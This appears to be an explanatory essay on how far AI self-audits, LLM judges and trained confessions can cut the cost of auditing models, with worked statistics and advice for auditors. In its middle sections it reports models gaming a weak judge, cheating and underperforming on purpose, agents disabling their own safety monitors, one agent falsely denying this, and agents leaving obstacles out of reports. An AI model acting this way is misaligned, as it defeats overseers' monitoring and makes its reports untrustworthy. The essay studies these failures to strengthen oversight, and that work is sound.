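Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge gives a wrong verdict on 100 of the 1,000. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and its own 100 mistakes are all rejections of right answers. Even then, only half of the 200 answers it rejects are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the answers' correctness is 0.44, so each label used with the judge is equivalent to at most 1.8 labels used without it. An auditor who wants to estimate this model's accuracy with a standard error of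 one percentage point needs 900 labelled answers without the judge and at least 500 with it.

Many judges would save less. The judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones saves at most 12% of the labels on a model that is right 70% of the time, because the squared correlation is 0.12. The theorem's condition doesn't apply to this judge, since its verdicts are right 75.5% of the time, but being slightly more accurate than the model isn't enough to save many labels.

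In experiments on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues found possible savings above one half only when the judge was clearly stronger than the judged model. The theorem also assumes that the auditor labels a random sample, so cleverer sampling might save somewhat more. The more important exception is a task that is much easier to judge than to do. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the standard method's maximum saving rises to three-quarters.

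A self-audit can reduce the number of labels needed, but not to zero. The reduction is probably smallest on the hardest tasks, where labels are most expensive.

### What trained confessions add

There is still a good case for asking a model about its own work, because doing so takes little effort and the model has access to information that an outside judge may lack. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model writing a confession can draw on the internal activations from its original answer, including reasoning that it never wrote down.

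OpenAI trains models to write a confession about their main answer. The confession lists the objectives that the answer should have met, reports whether it met each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps the reward for its answer and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

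Barak and colleagues allow for a judge that is easy to fool. If a false confession would deceive the judge half the time, an honest one still earns more reward on average, provided the judge recognises honest confessions more than half the time. This should often be so, because confirming one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

One test of this used a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to satisfy the judge without meeting the word counts, so the judge caught fewer and fewer failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy on failures rose to nearly 100%. This is some of the best evidence for self-reports, although a word count is unusually easy to confirm.

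In a wider set of tests, trained models were more likely to connect their bad behaviour to a failed objective instead of just expressing doubt. Results got worse on one test, of deliberate underperformance, mostly because of borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. OpenAI has also trained agents to call a reporting tool when they misbehave covertly. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) reports that this cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%.

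A confession comes right after the answer, in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that untrained models are too lenient on their own answers in this format, so the training has to overcome a bias as well as teach a skill. Barak and colleagues had not yet compared a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's. That comparison would help show whether the benefit of a model's access to its own activations outweighs its leniency.

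Confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose, because a model that misread the task reports success without having detected its error. Confessions are therefore weak on the same errors that other self-checks miss.

Self-audits also depend on the question. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer honestly what people ask and leave out what nobody thought to ask. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), judges reviewed their own verdicts for one bias at a time, such as a preference for long answers, but somebody had to name each bias first. With this review, the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B on the test for that preference rose from 76% to 92%. Across most combinations of model and bias, the method beat both a warning in the prompt and a separate critic trained to find biases.

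A model's admission that it misbehaved is stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 runs, admits 40 of the 50, and wrongly accuses itself in 1% of the other 950. About four in five of its admissions are true, and each is easy to follow up. Among the runs without an admission, 10 bad ones remain, or about 1%, down from 5% of all runs. Asking again may not find those 10, because a model that didn't notice a problem or won't report it will probably leave it out again.

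### Honest error and concealment

A false self-report can be an honest error, in which the model fails to detect what went wrong, or concealment, in which it has the information but reports something else. Neither the report nor a record of repeated acceptances shows which of these happened.

Honest errors and concealment need different remedies. Training for honesty can lead a model to disclose what it knows, but not what it has failed to notice. Better knowledge or a second way of working out the answer can fix an honest error but would do nothing about concealment. The rate of honest errors on a representative set of tasks should be a fair guide to the rate in use. Test results are a less reliable guide to concealment, because a model that conceals things might behave differently in a test.

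A model's leniency towards its own actions is weak evidence of concealment. Khullar and colleagues found this leniency in models they consider very unlikely to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own goals. They conclude that a monitor can act as if it were colluding with the agent when it isn't. A developer who has ruled out scheming also can't assume that self-monitoring works.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases that are harder to classify. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents doing routine coding work had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had read ordinary instructions as permission not to. One then falsely told the user that it had not removed its monitor. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*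 (2026), OpenAI was still investigating whether the models had been overzealous or tended to evade monitoring, and it had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

The agent probably didn't make the false denial out of ignorance, because it had considered the safeguards while doing the work. It may have summarized the work carelessly, and OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation. We can't tell from one case how often agents make false reports, but this one shows that an agent's direct statement about its own monitoring can be wrong, on a point anyone could check in the code's change history.

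An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a missing file stops it from running half of its tests, and it reports only that the other half passed. If it mentions the file as soon as someone asks about obstacles, it had the information all along. Such omissions matter for oversight even if they aren't deliberate, because a reader will assume there were no problems if the report mentions none.

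### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who receives a self-audit as evidence of safety should ask for its false acceptance rate on the model's own errors. The test should put the action where the real system places it in the conversation. It should also be run after the last round of training, because a model can learn to satisfy a judge, as in the word-count experiment, and an earlier test would then understate the rate. With 100 of the model's own errors, a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. For rare and serious failures, a developer may have only a few real cases. The developer can add planted cases but should report them separately.

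The auditor also needs to know who decided what counted as an error. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, every agent and judge came from one model family. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples used to test the judge, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this as a weakness. Agreement with the model's labels partly measures how much a judge agrees with another model from its own family.

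Once the rates are known, a pass mark has to take them into account. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them from a small labelled set and adjusts the threshold:

adjusted limit = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × intended limit

Suppose a system may fail in at most 10% of cases, and the judge detects 30% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of good cases. The adjusted limit on the flag rate is then 5% + (30% − 5%) × 10%, or 7.5%. A system that the judge flags 9% of the time appears to meet the 10% limit but actually fails in about 16% of cases. With a judge this weak, the result is also sensitive to small errors in these rates. If the true false alarm rate were 7% instead of 5%, a flag rate of 7.5% would mean a failure rate of only about 2%, not 10%. The auditor should therefore ask for margins of error on both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

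Some developers will report that every action passed several checks, but auditors should give that number no credit by itself. They can ask for at least two separate verdicts on each of the model's known errors, which is enough to estimate roughly how correlated the verdicts are. They can also ask for the same on good cases, to see whether extra checks mostly reject those. If the verdicts nearly always match, ten checks are worth little more than one, and none of them can catch an error in the model's blind spot. Using other models as checkers helps less than their number suggests, since Kohli found that nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

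All of these measurements use errors that somebody already knows about. To find unknown errors, the auditor needs to check a random sample of the cases that the self-audit accepted against evidence from outside the model, such as tests, logs, source documents or an expert's own work. Reviewing only the flagged cases shows how many alarms are false, but not which errors the self-audit missed. User complaints can help the auditor decide what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unexpected misbehaviour from the way users respond. These responses are evidence that the audited model didn't write. But complaints can't replace the random sample, because users miss errors too.

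If 300 randomly chosen accepted cases all turn out to be sound, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted cases are bad. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need a sample of about 30,000. Ten million accepted sessions with one serious failure in every 100,000 would contain 100 such failures, but a random sample of 300 would have only a 0.3% chance of including any of them. An auditor can therefore use random checks of a practical size to establish that ordinary errors are uncommon, but not that disasters are. For actions that nobody can undo, a clean self-audit is not enough evidence, and OpenAI's advice to keep human approval is sound.
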